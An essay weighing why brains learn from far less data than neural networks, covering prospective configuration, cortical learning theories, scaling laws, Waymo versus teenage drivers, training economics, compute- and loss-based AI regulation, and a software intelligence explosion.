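**Credit assignment** is the problem of determining which connections in a network to change after it makes an error. Backpropagation solves it by sending the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that brains were unlikely to do this, and many neuroscientists still agree.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to backpropagation called prospective configuration. The network's activity first settles into a pattern that fits the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result.

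Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and go on expecting the smell.

Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell. All three weights are 1, so both predictions are 1, but the right answers are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. With a step size of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from it to the sound, both to 0.8. This lowers the sound prediction to 0.64, but it also lowers the smell prediction from the correct value of 1 to 0.80.

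With prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at 2/3, the average of the values implied by the river (1), the silence (0) and the salmon (1). At that level the smell prediction would be too low, so the rule strengthens the unit's connection to the smell. With a step size of 0.5, the sound prediction falls to 0.65, about as far as before, but the smell prediction falls only to 0.93.

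Song and colleagues implemented this in **predictive coding networks**, a type of brain model, and chose the best step size for each method. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, as they presumably do in an animal. It also did better with few training examples, forgot less when it alternated between two tasks, and adapted better when the meaning of the labels kept changing. These tests used small networks, standard image collections and three simple reinforcement learning tasks.

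The rule also reproduced a result from an experiment on people. Participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way against a blue background and the other way against a red one. When the push they had felt with blue later came with a red background, they changed how they moved the next time they saw blue. A small network with prospective configuration did the same, because the push reactivated its unit for the blue context. In a network trained by backpropagation, the weights from that unit did not change. But both networks started from random weights, whereas people have years of practice at inferring what situation they are in. A network that had already learned to make such inferences might show the same behaviour even when trained by backpropagation.

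The larger problem for prospective configuration is scale. Gwern notes that researchers have proposed many biologically plausible learning rules since Hebb's in 1949, and argues that none has outperformed backpropagation. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), predictive coding roughly matched backpropagation on image classification in networks of up to seven layers and fell behind in deeper ones. It did best with a five-layer network and much worse with an 18-layer one, while backpropagation did best with the 18-layer network. Song and colleagues had reported an advantage with 15 layers, but they measured the average error during training, which depends more on how quickly a network learns than on its final accuracy.

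*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports later modifications that let predictive coding match backpropagation in networks of five, seven and ten layers. Nobody yet knows whether it can train a standard transformer. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) concludes that it would need hardware other than GPUs to compete with backpropagation. One reason is that the network's activity has to settle before the weights change, which takes many rounds of computation on a digital chip but might happen much faster in analogue circuits.

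### Whether the brain already uses something like backpropagation

Randall O'Reilly, who helped develop the 1995 theory of complementary learning systems, argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that the cortex approximates backpropagation without separate error signals. In his account, cells represent a prediction for about a tenth of a second and then the actual outcome for another tenth. If a cell becomes more active when the outcome arrives, it was not active enough during the prediction, so its active connections should strengthen. If it becomes less active, they should weaken.

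Jang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on pairs of connected cells outside the body. They made both cells fire at 25 or 50 pulses a second in each half of a 200-millisecond window, and repeated the pattern ten times. The synapse strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and didn't change when it stayed the same. A simple Hebbian rule would have strengthened the synapse most at a steady 50, when the cells were most active together.

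This is good evidence that synapses can respond to a change in activity, as O'Reilly's theory requires. It doesn't show that error signals travel correctly through many layers of a living cortex. If they do, the brain's slow learning uses roughly the same method as a neural network, and something other than that method must explain why people need less data.

The two theories may also be closer than they seem. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model that learns much as backpropagation does when feedback is weak. Strong feedback instead moves the cells' activity towards the right answer, as in prospective configuration.

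Recordings from learning brains could help settle whether the brain is a different kind of learner. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) used 1,056 artificial networks with known learning rules to study which measurements might identify a rule. Researchers can now also measure how connections change during fast learning. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, animals learned to control a brain–computer interface, and as they improved, connections within the motor cortex changed, with the changes concentrated among cells that were active before each attempt began. This suggests where some of the learning happens, but not which rule produces it.

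### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes concludes that a much more powerful kind of learning algorithm exists and that researchers haven't discovered it yet. Byrnes describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system that starts with random connections. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with the tasks their ancestors faced. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, but no simulation based on them comes close to human abilities.

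The brain proves that learning from a single trial is possible, but its learning algorithm may not be the only reason it can do this. The brain also has about 100 trillion synapses, inborn drives and a fast memory for events.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second could do a thousandth of that in about 290 days.

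Estimates of the brain's computation vary too much to confirm or refute Byrnes's guess. Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 4,200 incoming signals a second for each nerve cell comes to about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second for the whole brain, or roughly four such GPUs. Lee and Bruck's estimate of 10¹⁸ would take 10,000 of them. Memory is a bigger problem. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses hold about 59 terabytes, while a large gaming GPU has 24 gigabytes, so the guess is right only if a program can do without nearly all of that storage.

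A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a simple algorithm can still take a long time to find. The commenter wrote that a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, but that the research behind it took many years.

### Another arrangement of memories

A language model learns quickly from its prompt and slowly from training. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports that these two kinds of learning interact in a trained AI system much as working memory and long-term memory do in people. But ordinary language models have no close counterpart to the hippocampus, which can keep a memory of a new event after a person has stopped thinking about it.

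The blog post *How should a brain learn?* gives the example of a housemate, Anita, who drinks all the milk and doesn't replace it. The hippocampus stores the incident, while the neocortex combines many such incidents into the general belief that Anita is selfish. A model that reads about the incident in a prompt can draw the same conclusion, but it will lose both when the session ends unless another system saves them.

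This kind of arrangement doesn't require an unusual rule for slow learning. O'Reilly, who pairs BTSP with slow learning from errors, cites evidence that the fast changes in the hippocampus are mostly temporary. O'Reilly also cites studies from 2025 that found a similar mechanism in the neocortex's output cells.

Better memory can help a model a great deal in learning a new game. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning. But Astra had vast pretraining, and better memory might help much less in a model that had read only as much as a child hears.

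### Other built-in goals and priors

Marblestone looks for the difference in what the brain tries to learn. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered all but the last. In the interview with Patel, though, Marblestone left open whether different loss functions make learning more efficient.

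Curiosity is one built-in goal that researchers have tested. DeepMind's Agent57, from 2020, received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test, including some where earlier programs had hardly ever found a reward. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. In 2022, Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind reduced this to 390 million frames, or 75 days. Curiosity made the hardest games learnable, but the 200-fold reduction came from later improvements to the system, which still used gradient descent.

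If evolution explains why people learn so quickly, it probably did more to shape how they learn than to give them finished skills. Gwern points out that some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby can't crawl for more than 5,000 hours. Some of this delay is because babies are born at an early stage of physical development. Still, people seem to start life with fewer ready-made skills than many animals that learn far less later on.

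### The same kind of learner, only larger

Patel's figures of 100 trillion synapses and about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood work out to about 500,000 synapses per token. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has 0.25 parameters per token. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, has described brains as having many connections and few experiences, and language models as the reverse.

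In a 2023 interview that Gwern quotes, Hinton suggested that because GPT-4 stores so much knowledge in so few connections, "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us." He was comparing knowledge per connection, whereas critics of deep learning usually compare skill per example. Backpropagation could store more knowledge per connection than the brain does but gain less skill from each example.

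According to the standard scaling law, a model the size of the brain would still need far more data than a person does. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, but this could result from a better learning rule, better training signals or something else. Byrnes finds it coherent to explain the gap by the brain's size but rejects that explanation, partly because circuits in the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

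Gwern's "catapult" hypothesis gives a reason the scaling law might fail for brains. It is based on **grokking**, which researchers have seen in small networks that learn arithmetic. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, but much later in training it sometimes switches to a general method that works on both.

Gwern suggests that memorised solutions are easy to reach but depend on finely tuned weights, while general solutions are further away. Very large training steps could move a network out of a memorised solution, and a very oversized network might have smoother paths to a general one. On this view, the brain is such a network, trained with large steps on a small but varied set of experiences. It remembers few details and performs badly for a long time before it generalises well. Gwern thinks this could explain why adults forget their early childhood, but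 rates the whole hypothesis "unlikely".

Researchers could test the hypothesis with little compute by training small models on arithmetic with different step sizes and scoring them only on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems. If the hypothesis is right, errors on these problems should fall faster as data increases, given the right schedule of large steps. Gwern also proposes testing whether small image networks trained this way resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

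A full test might need 100 trillion parameters and 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. One pass over the text would take

6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²² operations,

so 150 passes would cost about as much as training a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. At ten bytes per parameter, the network would fill the memory of about 11,000 TPU v5p chips. That is expensive but possible for a leading company. If the network learned like a person with ordinary steps, size would be the main explanation. If it did so only with very large steps, Gwern would be right.

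The Slowrun entry from Q Labs moves slightly in this direction by using oversized models and cycling between large and small training steps. It cut data use 13-fold with only 18 parameters per token in each model, compared with the brain's 500,000 synapses per token.

### A teenager and a fleet of cars

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver by 2026. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or more than 300,000 times as much driving as the teenager needs.

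Counting the teenager's 93,000 waking hours before and during the lessons cuts the ratio to about 70. This is well below Patel's estimate of 1,000 to 10,000, but it leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo also trains on. Each billion adds as many hours as 360 teenagers have been awake. The teenager's total also overstates the relevant experience, since it includes hours in classrooms and in front of the television.

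Self-driving cars are also held to a higher standard of reliability than teenagers, who get a licence after a short test and then crash more often than experienced drivers. Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe. Much of a company's mileage therefore serves to check the system, so not all of it is needed for learning.

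If the teenager has a better rule for changing connections, a car's network should improve faster when engineers replace backpropagation with that rule and leave everything else the same. They could test this by training two copies of an already trained network on the same 20 hours of driving, using a different rule for each. Prospective configuration is a candidate for the better rule, but nobody has shown that it works in networks large enough to drive a car.

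A different arrangement of memories would explain only part of the brain's advantage, such as learning from a single event. A teenager who nearly hits a cyclist at a junction will probably slow down there the next day, whereas a car's network usually stays the same until its developers release an update. Fast memory for events is less likely to explain how people learn to steer, since Henry Molaison could improve at a motor skill without remembering the practice.

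The teenager brings goals and prior knowledge to the first driving lesson, including a fear of hitting someone and the knowledge that a child may run after a ball. Because of that fear, every near miss serves as a warning, while a system that learned only from crashes would rarely get any signal. Engineers can add such warnings by hand, but they have to anticipate what the system should avoid.

Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong post that disputes the efficiency gap, attributes most of the gap to priors, world models and size, and thinks size is especially important for driving. Tesla's car computer can hold at most about one parameter for every 3,000 synapses in the brain. Patel's argument that size saves little data applies to compute-optimal models, and a small network trained on a huge amount of data is far from compute-optimal. If the network's limited size added five times as much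 to its loss as its limited data did, the 2022 scaling law implies that a network of unlimited size could reach the same loss with about 1/600 of the data (a factor of 6^(1/0.28)). That law describes text, so the figure is only an illustration for driving. A company can also train a large network in a data centre and distil it into a smaller one for the car.

Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life makes the simple comparison unfair, but argues that no known algorithm could learn what the teenager has learned, even from the same data. This is a strong objection to explaining the gap by childhood experience alone. It doesn't show which of the four differences is responsible, because the teenager's brain differs from those algorithms in its learning rule, memory, inborn goals and size.

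Byrnes's argument that someone would already have used such an algorithm depends on how much compute it needs. If the network had to be as large as a brain, training it once on 100 billion tokens of sensory experience, which is within Patel's range for a whole childhood, would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, five times as many as training the 100-billion-parameter model. With the retinal estimate of 600 trillion tokens by age 12, it would take 30,000 times as many.

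Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, especially about how to train a world model that transfers to new situations. But Knoche expects these ideas to require more computation, while Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to need much less. A leading company could try the experiment now at the lower cost, but if the higher cost is right, the lack of any attempt so far is little evidence about whether existing algorithms would work.

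## What the critiques imply for the design of learning systems

A company deciding what to build needs to know whether a more efficient learner would be worth the cost of finding, which depends mostly on how often people will use what the system learns. The company does not need to know why brains learn from so little data.

### Training once and using the result many times

Patel's economic reply to the critics was that a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Suppose that teaching a model to check invoices costs $100 million in expert examples and computing. Each check then costs 50 cents to run, and a person would charge $5.50. The model saves $5 a check, so it breaks even after

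$100 million / $5 = 20 million checks.

If businesses need a billion checks a year, a model that costs $100 million to train saves them $5 billion a year, so it recovers its training cost in about a week. A learner that needed far less data might cut the training cost to $1 million, but the $99 million saved is small compared with the $5 billion the model saves each year.

For a task that comes up only 50,000 times a year, the same $100 million training cost would take 400 years to recover, while $1 million would take four. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why sample efficiency is most valuable for tasks too rare to recover the cost of expensive training.

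It is unclear how much of the economy consists of such tasks. Patel thinks the routine work of accountants and analysts is common enough for companies to train models on it directly, and notes that the firms supplying expert examples already earn billions of dollars a year. Other jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make their work more valuable.

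### Where the cost cannot be spread

One trained network could run in millions of robots, so expensive training could be worthwhile in robotics too. But the examples are hard to get, because an hour of robot demonstrations takes somebody an hour to produce, whereas much of the text for language models was already on the internet. Practice in a world model can replace some of those hours if the model is accurate enough.

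Spending more money doesn't always produce examples sooner. Many crops give a plant breeder only one harvest a year. Planting a thousand plots gives a thousand results in the same season, but when each experiment depends on the result of the last, a learner that needs three rounds instead of 20 finishes 17 years sooner. Running more copies of the model doesn't shorten the wait for each harvest.

Some knowledge exists in only one workplace, such as how a particular hospital schedules its operating theatres. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, estimates that companies could collect more than 300 years of experience in a common job if 1,000 people wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months. But if only one person does a job, four months of recording produces four months of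 experience, and the AI has to learn by shadowing that person, like an apprentice.

Companies may also refuse to share what they know, because an AI trained on their methods could help their competitors. Forethought expects them to make exclusive deals, in which a company's data trains an AI that only that company can use. Such a deal protects the company's secrets, but one customer must then pay for all the training, which makes sample efficiency more important.

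### Pooling what copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out in talks since 2023 that copies of a network can keep sharing what they learn after they go into use. Thousands of identical networks could each study something different and exchange their weight changes, so that each learns what the others have learned. This is data parallelism with the copies out in the world instead of in one data centre. If 1,000 delivery robots each practise for an hour and average their slopes, they all get an update based on 1,000 hours of practice.

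People can't exchange synapses in this way, because the connections in each brain suit that brain's own cells. They have to teach one another, mostly in words, which is much slower. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 80 trillion bits. A person talking at 200 words a minute, with 4 bits per token, would need about 140,000 years to convey that many bits. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, since many of its bits may be redundant and one good sentence can pass on what took years to discover.

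The copies also have to exchange updates before their weights diverge. Suppose a network predicts *u* × *v* × *x*, and the right value for *u* × *v* is 1. One copy has learned *u* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, and another has learned *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 2. Both are correct, but averaging their weights gives *u* = 1.25 and *v* = 1.25, so the product is about 1.56. Analogue in-memory chips would make it harder to pool what the copies learn, because weights adjusted to the quirks of one chip might not work on another.

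Pooling doesn't make any copy more sample-efficient. The robots still need 1,000 hours of practice between them, although they get it in an hour. Pooling also doesn't help a plant breeder who has to wait for the next harvest.

### Better data and better models

Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and thinks models got better mainly because developers gave them more and better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested part of this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took published recipes for building and training a model, and public collections of text, from 2019 to 2025, and trained networks on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text.

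Patel and Han compared the networks by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss on one fixed text would have been a poor measure because the networks had trained on different kinds of text. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same score 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would reduce it about 44-fold.

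The 2019 text, about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were collecting text from the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. A network trained only on the selected pages needs fewer tokens, but engineers first have to gather far more text than it will use. The 12-fold gain therefore brings us little closer to a learner that can learn from whatever data it encounters.

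Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a network with 300 million parameters on about 5.6 billion tokens. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about a million times as many. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to store useful text along with low-quality text. A leading company that selected its text very strictly would also have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

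Small runs can also make improvements in model design look less important than they are. Many of these improvements stopped large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs don't test. Others save little computation until the model is large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵.

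Patel's other evidence for the importance of data is that open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel argues that a rival can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, but can't copy hidden training methods this way. I find this less convincing, because methods also spread when engineers publish papers and change employers.

### The fall in loss during 2026

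In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The evaluation group METR analysed the figures, which cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

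The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a fall of 0.156 multiplies the typical probability a model gives the correct next token by *e*^0.156, or about 1.17. That probability had been rising by about 2 per cent a year and was now rising by 17 per cent.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. gw relies partly on public remarks by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and doesn't claim to be certain. The flat stretch before 2026 fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier.

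AI may also have done some of the research. METR attributed 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50 per cent after allowing for growth in the computing power available for experiments. Neither estimate is for OpenAI.

Part of the change could come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and the published figures may not correct for this. The 2024 change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the 2026 bend look sharper, but it can't explain the bend by itself.

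Ord's other objection is that newer models train on more code, which should lower their loss on code in particular. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open models on code, web text and other material. The relationship between loss and general ability changed little with the choice of text, which weakens the objection, at least for open models.

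Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show that OpenAI's models learn more from each example. The published chart plots loss against date and doesn't include the amount of text used to train each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same results plotted against training computation. According to the 2022 scaling law, giving the 4.1-billion-parameter model described earlier about 3.5 times as many parameters and as much text could lower its loss by 0.156 without any change in method.

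Size alone is a less likely explanation for very large models. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens is already within about 0.15 of the minimum loss, so no increase in size or data could lower its loss by 0.156. However, the formula comes from general text, and OpenAI measured loss on code. A change besides scale seems plausible, but it could be a better choice of training text. If a newer model of similar size reached the same loss on fewer tokens of similar text, OpenAI could show the improvement in sample efficiency by publishing the number of training tokens used for each result.

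### Bets on a different learner

Investors have become more willing to fund the search for better methods. Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026, has since raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company wants to train AI with less data and computation. The Decoder reports that it is also considering new loss functions and that it mentions robotics, retail and science as possible uses. Examples are slow to collect in robotics and science.

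Core Automation's founder, Jerry Tworek, also wants models that keep learning from experience. He left OpenAI because this kind of research was no longer a priority there.

Neither company appears to have published results showing a large gain in sample efficiency. They could test their methods cheaply in the Slowrun contest. A new learning rule that improved sample efficiency 100-fold there, compared with 13-fold for the Q Labs entry, would be strong evidence for these companies' approach, even if nobody knew how the rule would perform in a large model.

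### Whether limits on computation would still work

A much more efficient learner would also be harder for governments to regulate. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) points out that laws on advanced AI in several countries largely assume that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level system, the training run would use about 4,000 times fewer operations than that threshold. Regulators would also be unlikely to find it by tracking large data centres.

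Those data centres would still be useful. A company with 10,000 chips could train 10,000 such learners in different subjects, or run thousands of copies of the best one. Efficient learning might therefore increase demand for chips while making the size of a training run a less reliable guide to how dangerous the resulting system is.

Knoche, by contrast, expects learning from less data to take more computation. The Slowrun results support this for the methods known so far. Q Labs trained its models for 960 passes over 100 million tokens, or 96 billion tokens in total. The models matched what the standard recipe would achieve with about 1.3 billion different tokens. If the standard recipe used each of those tokens once, Q Labs processed about 74 times as many tokens to use one-thirteenth of the text. A threshold based on computation would still apply to that sort of learner, which might even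 reach it sooner.

Finding a new method also takes computation, even if using it later takes very little. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for research)^0.45.

If AI quadrupled research labour while computation stayed the same, progress would be only about 2.1 times faster. Tadepalli concludes that the model supports rules that restrict computation for research. Such rules could slow the search for an efficient learner, but they would do little to limit its use after someone published the method.

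Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure instead. Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. A limit on loss would apply no matter how little computation a company had used, which is an advantage if training methods are improving quickly.

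Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the data but notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, for general capability. Companies that could not lower their loss further would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

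Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit on loss might therefore cut the pace of progress roughly in half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, or that it would hold if companies had to focus on other improvements.

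A loss limit might also miss the kind of learner that critics of deep learning want. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. A system that learned from a small amount of text, as people do, might have a high loss on OpenAI's code and still be able to learn a new job in a week.

### Data shortages and self-improving AI

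According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This assumes that models that need huge amounts of data can invent a method that needs far less. Forethought thinks they probably can, in an essay about a **software intelligence explosion**, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing a matching increase in hardware.

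Forethought thinks running out of text wouldn't stop this process, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment and better software needs less data to reach the same ability. It expects more trouble from what it calls a **paradigm tax**. A model learns to work with transformers from the vast number of articles, tutorials and programs people have written about them. If it invented a replacement, none of that material would exist for the new design, and a few papers would not be enough for a learner with poor sample efficiency. The model could write its own tutorials and examples, but that would take time and computation.

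Data quality could cause another slowdown. Companies now improve their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. When AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. This is easiest in fields where it can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming.

Forethought argues that these obstacles would lengthen each step but progress would still speed up. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the last. The argument depends on the proportional delay staying about the same. If the second improvement took twice as long as it otherwise would and the third four times as long, all three would take 12 months and progress would not speed up. Forethought would be surprised if data problems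 more than doubled the length of the whole process, but it bases this on judgement rather than measurement.

Patel and Han's results matter for this estimate because forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume that past gains in software efficiency will continue, and Forethought accepts that many of those gains may have come from better data. Collecting and filtering human text can't keep improving models indefinitely. But Patel and Han also cite Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could do much of this work themselves by training small models on different data and comparing the results.

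Computation could be a more serious limit than data. Forethought says that an explosion might not happen if many software improvements work only at ever larger scales, since hardware would grow slowly. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small, assuming that companies measure software progress every few months, when the scale of their training has changed little, and has asked them to publish the data that would resolve the question.

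If automated researchers found an efficient learning method, Forethought expects it to work well beyond the tasks they used to develop it. AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers could check for this by developing a method on programming problems and then testing how quickly it learns accounting software or a new video game. Tests on a factory floor or in a hospital would still take as long as the work itself.
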